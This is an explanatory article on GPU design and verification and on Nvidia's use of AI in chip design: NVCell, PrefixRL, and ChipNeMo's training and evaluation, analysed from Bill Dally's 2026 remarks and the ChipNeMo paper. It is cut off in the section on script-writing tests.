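# Nvidia's use of AI for architecture exploration, bug handling and verification in chip design

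## How a GPU is designed, debugged and verified

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, and data centres now also use them to run AI models. The US company Nvidia designs GPUs, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Nvidia uses AI to compare possible designs, handle bugs and verify designs. Verification means checking before manufacture that a design behaves as its specification requires.

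Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors (tiny electronic switches) on two joined pieces of silicon (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). Merritt writes in *Silicon Volley*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that several engineering teams work together for as long as two years on one chip. The teams rely on electronic design automation (EDA), the software for designing, simulating, checking and laying out chips. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production, though the stages overlap a lot and teams often return to earlier ones. The main steps are the architecture specification, an executable model, the circuit code, the physical layout, tape-out and first silicon.

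### From specification to silicon

Architects start by deciding what the chip must do and setting targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area is the amount of silicon a circuit takes up, and more silicon costs more. The three targets conflict, since extra arithmetic units make a chip faster but use more silicon and power. Architects do most design-space exploration at this point, comparing many possible configurations before choosing one. They might ask whether a bigger cache (a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units) is worth the space it takes.

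To answer such questions, architects run programs on a rough software model of a chip that doesn't exist yet. *Need for Speed* (Villa, Lustig and colleagues, 2021) describes NVArchSim, a model built at Nvidia. It argues that too much precision is a hindrance, because a slow simulator keeps architects from evaluating new features in a reasonable time. NVArchSim's developers therefore added detail only where it made whole-system results more accurate, and could test designs on hundreds of workloads.

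The executable model is a program that produces the results the finished chip should produce, without describing the chip's circuits. Engineers can check the design's results against it. Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on…*, calls the company's version the "F model" and says verification is the longest part of getting from that model to tape-out.

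Designers then write the circuits as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), usually in SystemVerilog. A register is a small store of bits. RTL code specifies how the logic between registers computes what each register will hold after each tick of the chip's clock.

A small adder shows what this looks like. Suppose it accepts two 64-bit numbers whenever its input `start` is 1, and two clock cycles later it delivers their sum and sets its output `done` to 1. It adds the lower 32 bits in the first cycle and the upper 32 bits in the second. In between, it has to remember the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when people add on paper. One line of SystemVerilog does this:

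```
always_ff @(posedge clk) carry <= low_sum[32];
```

At each clock tick, the register `carry` takes the value of bit 32 of the lower sum, which is 1 exactly when the lower half has overflowed. The circuit can accept a new pair of numbers on every cycle because its lower half is free while the upper half finishes the previous pair.

The next stage is physical layout. Synthesis software translates the RTL into logic gates from a library of ready-made cells, and other tools place the cells on the chip and route the wires between them. This stage involves a second round of exploration, because many arrangements of gates compute the same sum but differ in speed, size and power. Each translation could introduce an error, so engineers check mathematically that the gates still do what the RTL describes.

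At tape-out, the design team sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils that light shines through to print each layer of the chip. The first chips, called first silicon, come back roughly two to four months later. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course modelled on industrial practice, in which testing of the returned chip starts with power, clock and reset before moving on to software. First silicon does not always work. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia Co-founders Remember Their Startup Roller Coaster Ride*, a co-founder recalled that the company's first graphics chip, the NV1, came back and "90 percent [didn't] work".

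Verification spans several of these stages, and *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cross-cutting activity. Engineers write tests while designers are still writing RTL, and a failed test can send the designers back to change the architecture. Checking continues after the chips return from the factory, and bug reports come in throughout the process.

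### How engineers check a design

Most checking is simulation, which means running the RTL as a program on ordinary computers. A testbench, which is code written around the design, feeds numbers to the adder, waits for `done` and compares the sum with the right answer. Engineers write some tests by hand. They also define which inputs are legal and have software generate millions of them at random, including combinations nobody thought of.

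Simulation can't test every case, even for one adder. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Even that count assumes that each addition is independent of the one before it, which a bug can easily make false.

Formal verification avoids this problem by analysing the circuit mathematically. Siemens' *How Can You Say That Formal Verification Is Exhaustive?* compares simulation to trying random values of x in a quadratic equation, and formal verification to solving for x. The software either proves that the design has a given property for every permitted input, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory.

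*A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) reports a bug in a floating-point adder at Centaur Technology, a small processor company. At one level of precision, the bug appeared for exactly one pair of numbers, so random tests would almost certainly have missed it. The proof ran in under an hour, but Centaur needed specialists and its own tools. Wong and colleagues also note that formal tools struggle with wide arithmetic circuits and with large designs. Design teams therefore tend to use formal proofs on selected blocks and simulation on the whole chip.

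Engineers write the statement to be proved as an assertion, a precise rule in code that the design must always obey. For the adder, one assertion could be that `done` is 1 exactly two cycles after `start` is 1. A second could be that the result then equals the sum of the two input numbers. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Hardware Verification* (2025) explains that the same assertion works in a simulator, which flags any violation that occurs during a test, and in a formal tool, which determines whether one could ever occur. But a proof covers only what the assertion states, so an adder that always output zero on time would still satisfy the first assertion.

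Coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the lines, branches and signals that the tests have reached. Functional coverage counts situations that engineers listed in advance, such as a carry between the adder's two halves, or two additions in consecutive cycles. Tests that always wait for one addition to finish before starting the next can execute every line of the code without ever producing two additions in consecutive cycles. According to Wong and colleagues, 90% of test cases take little time, but the remaining 10% can take weeks of targeted work.

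Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology…*, tested a whole GPU, Vortex, whose code is public. They compared its RTL with a reference model instruction by instruction. On the main configuration, their tests reached 98.1% of the situations they had listed for the GPU's internal structure and memory interface, excluding those the hardware cannot produce. They also deliberately corrupted single bits to confirm that each checker could report a failure. This precaution seems well worth copying, since a clean pass can come from a broken checker as well as from a correct design. Even full coverage would not prove the design correct, because it only shows that the tests reached the listed situations, and the list may have gaps.

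Simulation is too slow for running real software on a whole GPU, so companies use emulators, large machines full of reprogrammable hardware that engineers configure to behave like the new chip. Wong and colleagues put their speed at about 50 million clock cycles a second, a thousand times faster than simulation. One second of work on a GPU with a 2 GHz clock is two billion cycles, which would take 40 seconds on such an emulator and about 11 hours in simulation. Running a graphics driver on the whole emulated design can expose bugs that depend on how the parts interact. CGW's *Inside Nvidia's Emulation Lab* (2011), Nvidia's own account, says testing of a new chip starts with checking whether it can draw a triangle and whether it can draw a red one. Nvidia also used emulators for Blackwell.

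### The life of a bug

Suppose the adder's designer had written this version of the carry logic (the bug is invented, but the kind of mistake is ordinary):

```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (!start)            carry <= 0;
  else if (low_sum[32])  carry <= 1;
```

This code clears the carry only in cycles when no new numbers arrive, so single additions come out right. But when an addition without a carry directly follows one with a carry, the old 1 is still in the register, and the second sum is too large by 2³². The adder's own tests all passed because they always left a gap between additions.

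The adder goes into a larger unit that calculates memory addresses. One night, during the regression run (the large set of tests that engineers repeat as the design changes), a test program reads the wrong data and its result differs from the reference model's. A script files a bug report with the name of the test, the version of the RTL, the first wrong value, and the random seed (a number that lets anyone regenerate the same inputs).

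In the morning an engineer triages the report, deciding what it means, how urgent it is and who should fix it. Eleven other tests failed in a similar way, so she links them to the same report. She also considers whether the fault might be in the test or the reference model instead of the design. Moussa and colleagues' comparison, for example, exposed faults in the Vortex RTL and also a bug in how the reference model fetched instructions. Here the test looks sound and the wrong data came from memory, so she assigns the report to the memory team.

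That turns out to be the wrong team. A memory engineer reruns the test with the same seed, records every signal on every clock cycle, and finds that the memory returned what was stored at the address it received, but the address was off by 4,294,967,296. He adds this to the report and passes it to the adder's designer, who recognises the number as 2³² and soon finds the leftover carry.

The designer fixes the bug by restoring the original single line, then reruns the failing test with the same seed. The team then reruns the whole regression suite, because a fix can break something else. Before closing the bug report, they add consecutive additions to the coverage list and write an assertion that the sum is correct. Only a few lines of code change, and most of the effort goes into reading logs, working out whose bug it is and keeping the bug report up to date. Merritt describes that last task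 as time-consuming at Nvidia too.

### Why late bugs cost more

Before tape-out, fixing this bug takes some engineering time and computing. Once layout is under way, the fix takes more work because engineers must also change the gates and check again that they match the RTL. After tape-out, the mistake is in the masks. Sometimes a change to the chip's software can avoid the problem. Otherwise the company needs new masks for some or all of the layers and has to wait for the factory again. According to Wong and colleagues, a full set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars and another round adds months. They estimate that a three-month delay to an AI chip costs billions of dollars. Diagnosis is also harder after tape-out, because engineers can see only what a real chip's pins and debugging circuits expose, whereas a simulator can record every signal.

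Nvidia once staked its survival on verifying a chip in simulation. The hosts of the podcast Acquired recounted to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had about six months of cash left in 1997. It tested its RIVA 128 chip entirely in simulation and spent the remaining money on a production run without ever having a physical prototype.

Blackwell is a more recent example of an expensive late change. In August 2024 NVIDIA told investors that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips that are usable, and that provisions for low-yielding material had helped to lower its profit margin (NVIDIA, 2024). An earlier press report described a delay of three months or more (cited in Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). Huang said the chip "was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to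 be low" (quoted in Shibu, 2024, *‘100% Nvidia’s Fault’*). The flaw was therefore different from the adder bug, and better testing of the RTL would probably not have caught it.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

Three kinds of AI come up repeatedly in chip design. The first is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on huge amounts of text and code and can answer questions, write prose and write code. It could summarise the history of the adder bug or draft an assertion from a written specification. Its output can be fluent but wrong, so Zheng and colleagues want simulators and formal tools to check everything it produces.

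Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For the adder, the program might repeatedly rearrange the gates and earn a higher reward for a smaller circuit that is still fast enough for the chip's clock. The method suits exploration because software can measure each attempt.

An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs tools and acts on the results. Given the failing test, it could rerun the simulation, read the log, edit the RTL and try again. Zheng and colleagues note that a model can take in only so much text at once, and that the code, logs and signal recordings from a large chip can easily exceed that limit.

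## What Nvidia's chief scientist has said about AI in chip design

On 18 March 2026, Bill Dally described Nvidia's uses of AI in chip design during an on-stage conversation with Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research. They spoke at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, in San Jose. Nvidia's *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions* (2026) lists the session as "Advancing to AI's Next Frontier". The conversation also covered AI agents, energy use and education.

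Dally has been Nvidia's chief scientist since January 2009. The National University of Singapore, which hosted a lecture by him, reports that he previously spent 12 years at Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department (NUS, 2026). He leads Nvidia Research, a group of more than 300 researchers, according to Applied Materials' *Bill Dally*.

The press coverage mixes quotations from Dally with reporters' paraphrases. PC Gamer printed the longest quotations, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* alternates between quotation and paraphrase, and Computer Weekly (2026) mostly paraphrases. Small differences suggest that the reporters transcribed by ear. PC Gamer quotes Dally as calling verification "the real long pole", while Tom's Hardware has "the really long pole" and misnames the tool NVCell as "NB-Cell". The quotations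 are probably reliable because they agree in substance. The paraphrases need more care, since a reporter can easily present a plan as a fact or attribute one speaker's remark to the other.

| Task | Source of the claim | In use or an aim? | Time before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing standard cells | Dally's quoted words | In use | Ten months for eight people, then one night |
| Designing adders | Dally's quoted words | A working program | None given |
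| Answering engineers' questions | Dally's quoted words | In use | None given |
| Summarising and routing bug reports | Paraphrase in Computer Weekly | Reported as in use | None given |
| Exploring architectures | Paraphrase in Tom's Hardware | Reported as in use | None given |
| Verifying designs | Dally's quoted words | An aim | None given |

The only before-and-after figure concerns standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that synthesis software combines into larger ones. Each time Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 of them. Dally, quoted in PC Gamer, said this used to take eight people about ten months, and that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. He said the results match or beat the human designs on size, power and delay. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI,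 one algorithm proposes layouts, and a reinforcement learning program then repairs breaches of the factory's rules, such as wires that run too close together. The program receives a reward for each breach it repairs and a small penalty for each step. This job is unusually easy to automate because software can check the rules. The comparison leaves out the labour of building NVCell, which Dally thought was on its second or third version, and any work that engineers still do on the cells afterwards.

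### Exploring architectures

It is unclear whether Dally claimed that AI explores GPU architectures. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia uses AI agents to try many designs, compare possible directions for a chip and discard the weaker options, so that engineers can settle early trade-offs much sooner, but the passage contains no quotation. Computer Weekly does not make this claim about Nvidia's current tools. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists "exploring novel layouts" as one of five stages where Nvidia applies AI, but describes only the other four.

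Dally may have said it, but a reporter could also have confused him with Dean. Computer Weekly quotes Dean describing how he would ask a model in plain language to look for new ways of training AI systems, after which "it will go off and do those experiments". There is a further reason for doubt. Just before the disputed passage, Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia uses AI for place and route, the arranging and wiring of a chip's parts, but in Computer Weekly it is Dean who brings up that subject, as a success of Google's. Nvidia could easily be doing both things too, so this is only weak evidence of a mix-up.

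The word "agent" could also have caused confusion. Researchers in reinforcement learning use it for any program that learns by trial and error, not just for language models that run tools. PC Gamer writes that AI agents are exploring different ways of designing chips, and supports this with a quotation about PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning program that designs adders. A reporter who heard that an agent tries out many designs and keeps the good ones might reasonably have thought this meant designs for whole chips.

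The published accounts therefore don't settle what Dally said about architecture. A video of the session should settle it, and the chip-design part starts at around 24 minutes. In the quotations the press printed, he makes a much narrower claim about exploration, which is that PrefixRL finds "totally bizarre designs" for adders that are 20 or 30% better than human ones. Improving such a small circuit is useful, but it doesn't help an architect decide how much cache a GPU should have.

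The difference matters because Dally thinks most of the gains in GPU performance come from architecture. In his NUS lecture, as transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said that the performance of a single Nvidia GPU on AI work had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years. Better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of only about three. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 32, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less energy than multiplying two 32-bit ones. Instructions that do more arithmetic at once also helped a lot. So NVCell speeds up the move to new processes, which Dally considers a minor source of progress now.

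He also described a choice that an exploration tool would have to help with. Architects must fix the ratio between a chip's arithmetic capacity and the rate at which it can fetch data from memory. If a program needs the same ratio, every part of the chip stays busy. A language model writing its answer one word at a time needs a lot of data and little arithmetic, so the memory runs at full capacity while the arithmetic units sit idle. No ratio suits every program, and architects have to choose one before they know which programs customers will be running in a few years' time. An AI system could try many more ratios than people can, but the uncertainty about future programs would remain.

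### Bug reports and questions from junior engineers

Computer Weekly reports, again in the reporter's words, that ChipNeMo can summarise bug reports and "automatically routes them to the right designers". Correct routing would have kept the faulty adder's bug report from going to the memory team first. But the symptom and the cause in that case were in different parts of the chip, which would presumably make routing hard for a model too. Computer Weekly doesn't report how often the routing is right or whether an engineer confirms it.

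It is also unclear which model does this work. Computer Weekly credits ChipNeMo, although BugNeMo's name suggests that it is the one. Tom's Hardware quotes Dally naming both models and then describing them as a single general language model that Nvidia had trained further on its internal design documents and RTL. In his quoted remarks, he doesn't explain what BugNeMo does differently.

Dally was much more specific about using ChipNeMo to teach junior designers. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that senior designers "spend an enormous amount of their time explaining" simple things to junior ones, such as how a texture unit (the part of a GPU that applies images to surfaces) works. Junior designers can now ask ChipNeMo instead, which he called one of the biggest gains. This benefit is believable because the questions are common and Nvidia's documents already contain the answers. Its size depends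 on how often ChipNeMo's answers are right, because junior designers are the least likely to notice a wrong one. PC Gamer's writer raised the same worry in a joke.

### Verification

Dally described using AI for verification as an aim. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia "uses AI for design verification", but a few lines later it quotes him saying only that the company is "looking at how we can use AI" to prove more quickly that designs work. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* stays closer to his words and reports that his team is working on it. Nvidia may already use AI for parts of verification, and summarising a bug report from a failed test would arguably count, but Dally doesn't say in the quoted remarks that it does.

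His use of "prove" is also ambiguous. He could have meant formal verification, where AI might write assertions for a formal tool. Or he could have meant gathering enough evidence that a chip will work, which at Nvidia still takes a great deal of simulation and emulation, and where AI might choose better tests or read logs. The benefit he mentioned was speed, and he didn't claim that AI would catch bugs that engineers now miss.

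The most informative part of Dally's remark is probably "long pole", a project-planning term for the task that takes longest and so determines when the project can finish. If verification is the long pole between the executable model and tape-out, saving time on other tasks doesn't by itself bring tape-out closer. ChipNeMo could save every senior designer an hour a day, but tape-out would come no sooner unless, for example, the designers spent that hour on verification. Nvidia could therefore have impressive AI tools at several stages and still take about as long to design a GPU. This also explains why Dally singled out verification, even though it was the stage where he had least to report.

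### How large the savings could be

For the NUS lecture on 20 May 2026, the index to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lists a figure of 3,000 person-years, labelled "Effort to design a new GPU". The entry comes 22 seconds after an audience member asked which areas of computing deserve more work, so Dally may have been suggesting chip design as one of them. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because it's unclear from the label whether it includes software or circuits that Nvidia reuses from earlier chips, and the transcript has errors. For instance, the transcript attributes the moderator's questions to the university's president, although NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) names Tulika Mitra, the dean of computing, as moderator.

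Even so, the 80 person-months for a standard-cell library is just under seven person-years, or about 0.2% of 3,000. The share per GPU is probably even smaller, because Nvidia needs a new cell library for each manufacturing process and often builds several generations of GPU on one process. According to Dally's lecture, three successive generations, Pascal, Volta and Turing, all used a 16-nanometre process. NVCell has apparently removed nearly all the labour from a task that was a very small part of designing a GPU.

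Dally's hopes for ChipNeMo were modest by comparison. In 2023, he told EE Times that even "a couple percent improvement in productivity" would make the model worthwhile, and that Nvidia was aiming for quite a bit more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ChipNeMo LLM Will Help Design Chips*. Two per cent of 3,000 person-years is 60 person-years, about nine times what NVCell saves. This estimate is probably high, because it assumes that everyone in the total benefits equally, while Dally was talking about designers and the total presumably includes other people. But a small gain across a whole project can save more time than nearly eliminating one task. The press accounts of the GTC conversation don't give a percentage that would show whether Nvidia reached even the lower figure.

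### A GPU designed by agents

At GTC, Dally also said, "I'd love to simply say, 'Design me a new GPU'", and then go skiing for a couple of days while the system did the work, according to Computer Weekly. He added that this was a long way off. He expects that a master agent will eventually direct specialised sub-agents, which would negotiate with each other over the architecture. "They'll have the same kind of meetings we have, but between agents," he said. *What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026) describes sub-agents that create particular functions on the chip or fix bugs, and that try again if the results aren't good enough.

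The picture plausibly describes how design teams settle disagreements. The engineers responsible for a cache and those responsible for the arithmetic units want the same area, and someone has to decide who gets it. It is less clear why software should copy the meetings, since a single program could in principle weigh both requests at once. One practical reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so no single agent could take in the whole design.

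Designing a chip in the two days Dally spends skiing would also require much faster checking. Dean complained in the same conversation that agents already work so quickly that ordinary programming tools, such as compilers, hold them up. The problem is worse in chip design, where simulating one second of a GPU's work takes hours. Agents that finished their negotiations in a minute would still have to wait for the result. Emulators are much faster, but Nvidia has a limited number of them. So Dally's vision depends on the same advance in verification that he said Nvidia was still looking for.

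He was similarly cautious in Singapore about AI replacing chip designers. NUS Computing quotes him as saying that "Hardware design still requires substantial human creativity" and that there would "continue to be strong opportunities in hardware". *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* summarises him more bluntly, as predicting that AI agents will take coding jobs but not hardware design. His exact wording is uncertain, because NUS Computing seems to have tidied its quotations. It quotes Dally as saying that good architecture means "designing instructions that are complex enough to amortise overhead", but the transcript has "figuring out how to come up with a complex enough instruction". The meaning is the same there, and probably in the remark about creativity too. He also had reason to encourage students to study hardware, since he was answering questions at a university and Nvidia needs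 to hire them.

### How far to trust an insider

Dally is in a good position to know which tools Nvidia has built, what they are for, and which stage of design takes longest. Outsiders can't easily find this out, but there is little reason to doubt him. His less flattering remarks about AI deserve particular weight because Nvidia sells the hardware that most AI runs on and promotes it at GTC, so a speaker there has a strong incentive to make AI sound capable. Dally nevertheless said that AI was a long way from designing a GPU, and he presented AI in verification as something Nvidia was still working on.

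He is less well placed to know how much difference the tools make in daily work. If a GPU takes 3,000 person-years of work over up to two years, around 1,500 people are working on it at any time, and most of them must be outside his group of about 300 researchers. He is likely to hear about a tool that worked well sooner than about one that engineers tried twice and gave up on. The articles about the talk add no independent evidence on this, because they all report the same conversation.

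Even a senior and candid observer could not detect a gain of a couple of per cent, the size Dally hoped for in 2023, just by observing successive projects. Each GPU differs from the last in size, manufacturing process and number of new features, and any of these could change the effort required by far more than 2%. Detecting so small a gain would take a direct comparison of similar engineers doing similar tasks with and without the model, or at least careful records of how long the same kind of task took before and after. The standard-cell figure is persuasive because the change was enormous and the task stayed much the same from one process to the next. Dally offered no comparison of that kind for exploration, bug handling or verification.

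## How ChipNeMo was trained and how engineers rated its answers

Nvidia compared ChipNeMo with other models, but it measured the quality of the answers, not how much time they saved. *ChipNeMo*, which Liu, Ene and colleagues published in October 2023, describes the training and most of the tests. The team, which included Dally, expanded the paper in 2024 after training a larger model. They mainly compared ChipNeMo with GPT-4 and with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Both came out in 2023, and general models have improved greatly since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

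A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. A model trained on public text can explain what a cache is, but not how the caches in Nvidia's next GPU work, because Nvidia keeps its documents about them secret. Liu and colleagues trained such a model further on Nvidia's own files, a step they call domain-adaptive pretraining.

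### The base model and the training text

Reports disagree about which general model Nvidia started from. Merritt describes an Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters (weights), and an IEEE Spectrum interview with Dally from the same week gives the same figure. But the paper and *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describe Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 2024 version of the paper adds one with 70 billion. Nvidia probably adapted several base models in the same way, since Merritt, IEEE Spectrum and the paper all mention about 24 billion tokens of specialised text. The published test results are for the Llama 2 versions, and a result for one version of ChipNeMo may not hold for another.

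Liu and colleagues collected the text with scripts that searched Nvidia's file systems and internal websites. They then changed the proportions before training:

| Kind of text | Collected (billions of tokens) | Used in training (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Documentation | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Verification files | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Bug reports | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Other internal text | 2.0 | 2.9 |
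| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Public code from GitHub | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Nvidia's researchers used only half of the design code because much of it had no explanatory notes. They repeated the design documents two to four times and included public text to preserve the model's general English and coding ability.

According to PC Gamer, Dally said in 2026 that the training text included "all of the RTL for every GPU ever designed at Nvidia". Either he was speaking imprecisely or he meant a later model.

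The team assumed that most internal data was good and did little to check its quality beyond using scripts to remove exact duplicates and files that were extremely long or short. Some of the data was evidently bad, because the prediction error jumped at about the same points in training for models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues blamed "bad data" for the jumps but left it in because they saw no lasting harm. Outdated documents are a bigger worry for engineers. Thirty years of documents must include many of them, and a model trained on them all could easily describe an old GPU when asked about a new one.

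### Tokens and pretraining

Before training, the team extended Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens suits ordinary text, so it may split a word that is common in chip code into several pieces. Liu and colleagues trained a second tokenizer on chip-design text and added about 9,000 of its tokens that Llama 2 lacked and that are rare in other text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the team set each new token's initial list to the average of the lists for the pieces it replaced.

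Changing the tokenizer made little difference. The same chip-design text took 1.6 to 3.3% fewer tokens, which slightly reduces the compute needed for training, and the 13-billion-parameter model was about as accurate with the original tokenizer.

Pretraining then worked as it had for Llama 2, with the model predicting each next token and adjusting its weights after every batch of about a million tokens. After 23,200 batches it had gone through the whole mix once. This took about 20,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) for the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta had used 1.72 million GPU-hours to train the original, so the adaptation added about 1.2% to that total. On 128 GPUs, the number Nvidia used for the smaller models, it would take about a week.

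The team had to make small adjustments to the weights. When they made the adjustments 60 times larger on the 7-billion-parameter model, its average score on chip-design questions fell from 49.8% to 25.5%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 44.6% to 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also tried LoRA, which uses less computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. LoRA raised the 13-billion-parameter model's chip-design score from 47.1% to 49.6%, while training all the weights raised it to 57.7%.

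Multiple-choice tests give some idea of what the largest model learned. Nvidia's experts helped write the questions, and the table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Subject | Questions | Llama 2 70B | ChipNeMo 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own designs | 94 | 52.3 | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Scripts for design tools | 74 | 64.9 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Bugs | 70 | 56.9 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Circuit design in general | 227 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 79.0 |

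The largest gain by far was on Nvidia's own designs, where ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 by 18 points. GPT-4 was still clearly ahead on general circuit design, which textbooks cover. So the adaptation seems to have worked mostly by teaching the model private facts, and much less by improving its general engineering ability. The results for writing Verilog fit this explanation. On VerilogEval, a public test, ChipNeMo 70B solved 27.6% of the problems with human-written descriptions despite training on billions of tokens of Nvidia's design code, while Llama 2 70B solved 30.8% and GPT-4 solved 43.5%.

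### Learning to answer questions

After pretraining, a model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. To do that, it needs a further round of training, called alignment, on examples of requests with good answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues used 56,000 examples from a public collection of conversations. They added 1,430 written by Nvidia's experts, of which 302 were about design knowledge, 480 were about scripts and 648 were about bug reports.

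The Nvidia team mostly used a method called SteerLM. They trained a scoring model on public data to rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then used it to label each of the experts' examples, and trained ChipNeMo to produce answers that matched the labels. Users can therefore ask ChipNeMo for an answer with particular qualities, such as high correctness and moderate length.

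The team also tried pretraining a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already aligned for chat, but training on Nvidia's files destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation and left it "useless for downstream tasks". Nvidia therefore had to start from the unaligned Llama 2 and do the alignment itself, with less and probably worse data than Meta had.

### How retrieval finds an answer

Even an adapted model can state false things confidently, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training text. Nvidia therefore added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

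In one of the paper's examples, an engineer asks what a certain buffer in the memory system is for. Nvidia has already split about 1,800 documents into 67,000 passages of about 512 characters, or roughly 85 words, each. A small model called the retriever has turned every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same to the question, and software picks the eight passages whose lists are closest to the question's. According to one passage, replies can come back in a different order from the requests because the memory is divided into parts, and the buffer puts them back in order. The software pastes all eight passages into the prompt above the question, and ChipNeMo answers that the buffer reorders the replies.

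Eight passages come to only about 700 words, so the retriever has to pick the right ones. Liu and colleagues improved it by training it on 3,000 automatically generated examples. For each example, they took a random passage, had a language model write a question that the passage answered, and found other passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. The retriever learned to rank the right passage above the others. In the 2023 tests, it did twice as well as it had before this training, and 30% better than Sentence Transformer, a standard alternative.

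Retrieving the right passage isn't always enough. In another example, an engineer asks for the "support DL" (presumably distribution list, a kind of mailing list) for problems with building a project. The retriever finds a passage that contains the right name but doesn't identify it as a mailing list. A model trained on thousands of Nvidia's internal pages may still recognise it as one, and this is the main reason to combine retrieval with adaptation.

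### The 88-question test

To test the chatbot, designers wrote 88 questions about hardware specifications, test procedures and the software that builds Nvidia's designs. They also recorded the correct answers and the passages that contained them. People then rated each model's answers on a seven-point scale. These are the average ratings, with the Llama 2 and ChipNeMo models all aligned by SteerLM:

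| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, public examples only | 5.12 | 5.68 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, with Nvidia's examples | 4.80 | 5.26 |

Adaptation added 3.1 points without retrieval and 2.2 with it. Retrieval added 1.5 points to Llama 2 but only 0.6 to the better version of ChipNeMo, presumably because ChipNeMo had already learned much of what the retrieved passages contained. ChipNeMo without retrieval scored higher than GPT-4 with it.

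Better retrieval alone wouldn't have closed that gap. Liu and colleagues also average the scores separately for questions where the retriever found the right passage and questions where it missed, and these averages imply that it found the right passage about 70% of the time. Even with the right passage, GPT-4 averaged 4.77, about the same as the 4.78 that the better version of ChipNeMo averaged without it.

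Adding the experts' own examples lowered the chatbot's rating from 5.68 to 5.26. Liu and colleagues blame a poor fit between the examples and SteerLM's labels. The scoring model had no training in chip design, and it gave the experts' answers slightly lower marks for quality, helpfulness and correctness than other answers. ChipNeMo may therefore have learned to treat expert answers as mediocre and to avoid them when a user asked for high quality. But chance could explain some of the drop. If single ratings typically vary by two points, an average over 88 questions is uncertain by about 0.2. The gap between ChipNeMo and Llama 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

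A more serious concern is that, according to the paper's list of contributions, the same four authors designed the chatbot, supplied training examples and test questions, and carried out the evaluation. They were well qualified to spot a wrong answer about an Nvidia GPU, and few outsiders could have replaced them. But they had a stake in the result, and it's unclear whether they knew which model had written each answer.

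The two versions of the paper also show how unstable such ratings can be. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model scored 7.4 out of 10 with retrieval, the same as ChipNeMo 13B. In 2024 the same Llama model, apparently on the same 88 questions, scored 3.86 out of 7. A rating of 7.4 out of 10 corresponds to about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, so either the raters became much stricter or something else in the test changed. The 2023 results suggested that a much larger general model with retrieval could match an adapted one, but the 2024 results suggested that it was far worse. Comparisons within one version are safer than any single score, but even they can change when the team repeats the test.

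### Writing scripts

Chip designers write many short programs, called scripts, to control their tools. A script might list every path through a circuit that is too slow for the clock. Liu and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on scripts for two tools, a Python library that Nvidia had written for its own use and a commercial program for checking circuit timing, which takes commands in the Tcl language.

Easy and medium tasks needed a few lines of code, and software checked the results. A model passed a task if at least one of its five attempts worked. Hard tasks came from engineers' real work and needed tens of lines. For these, engineers gave the model's single attempt a score out of 10.

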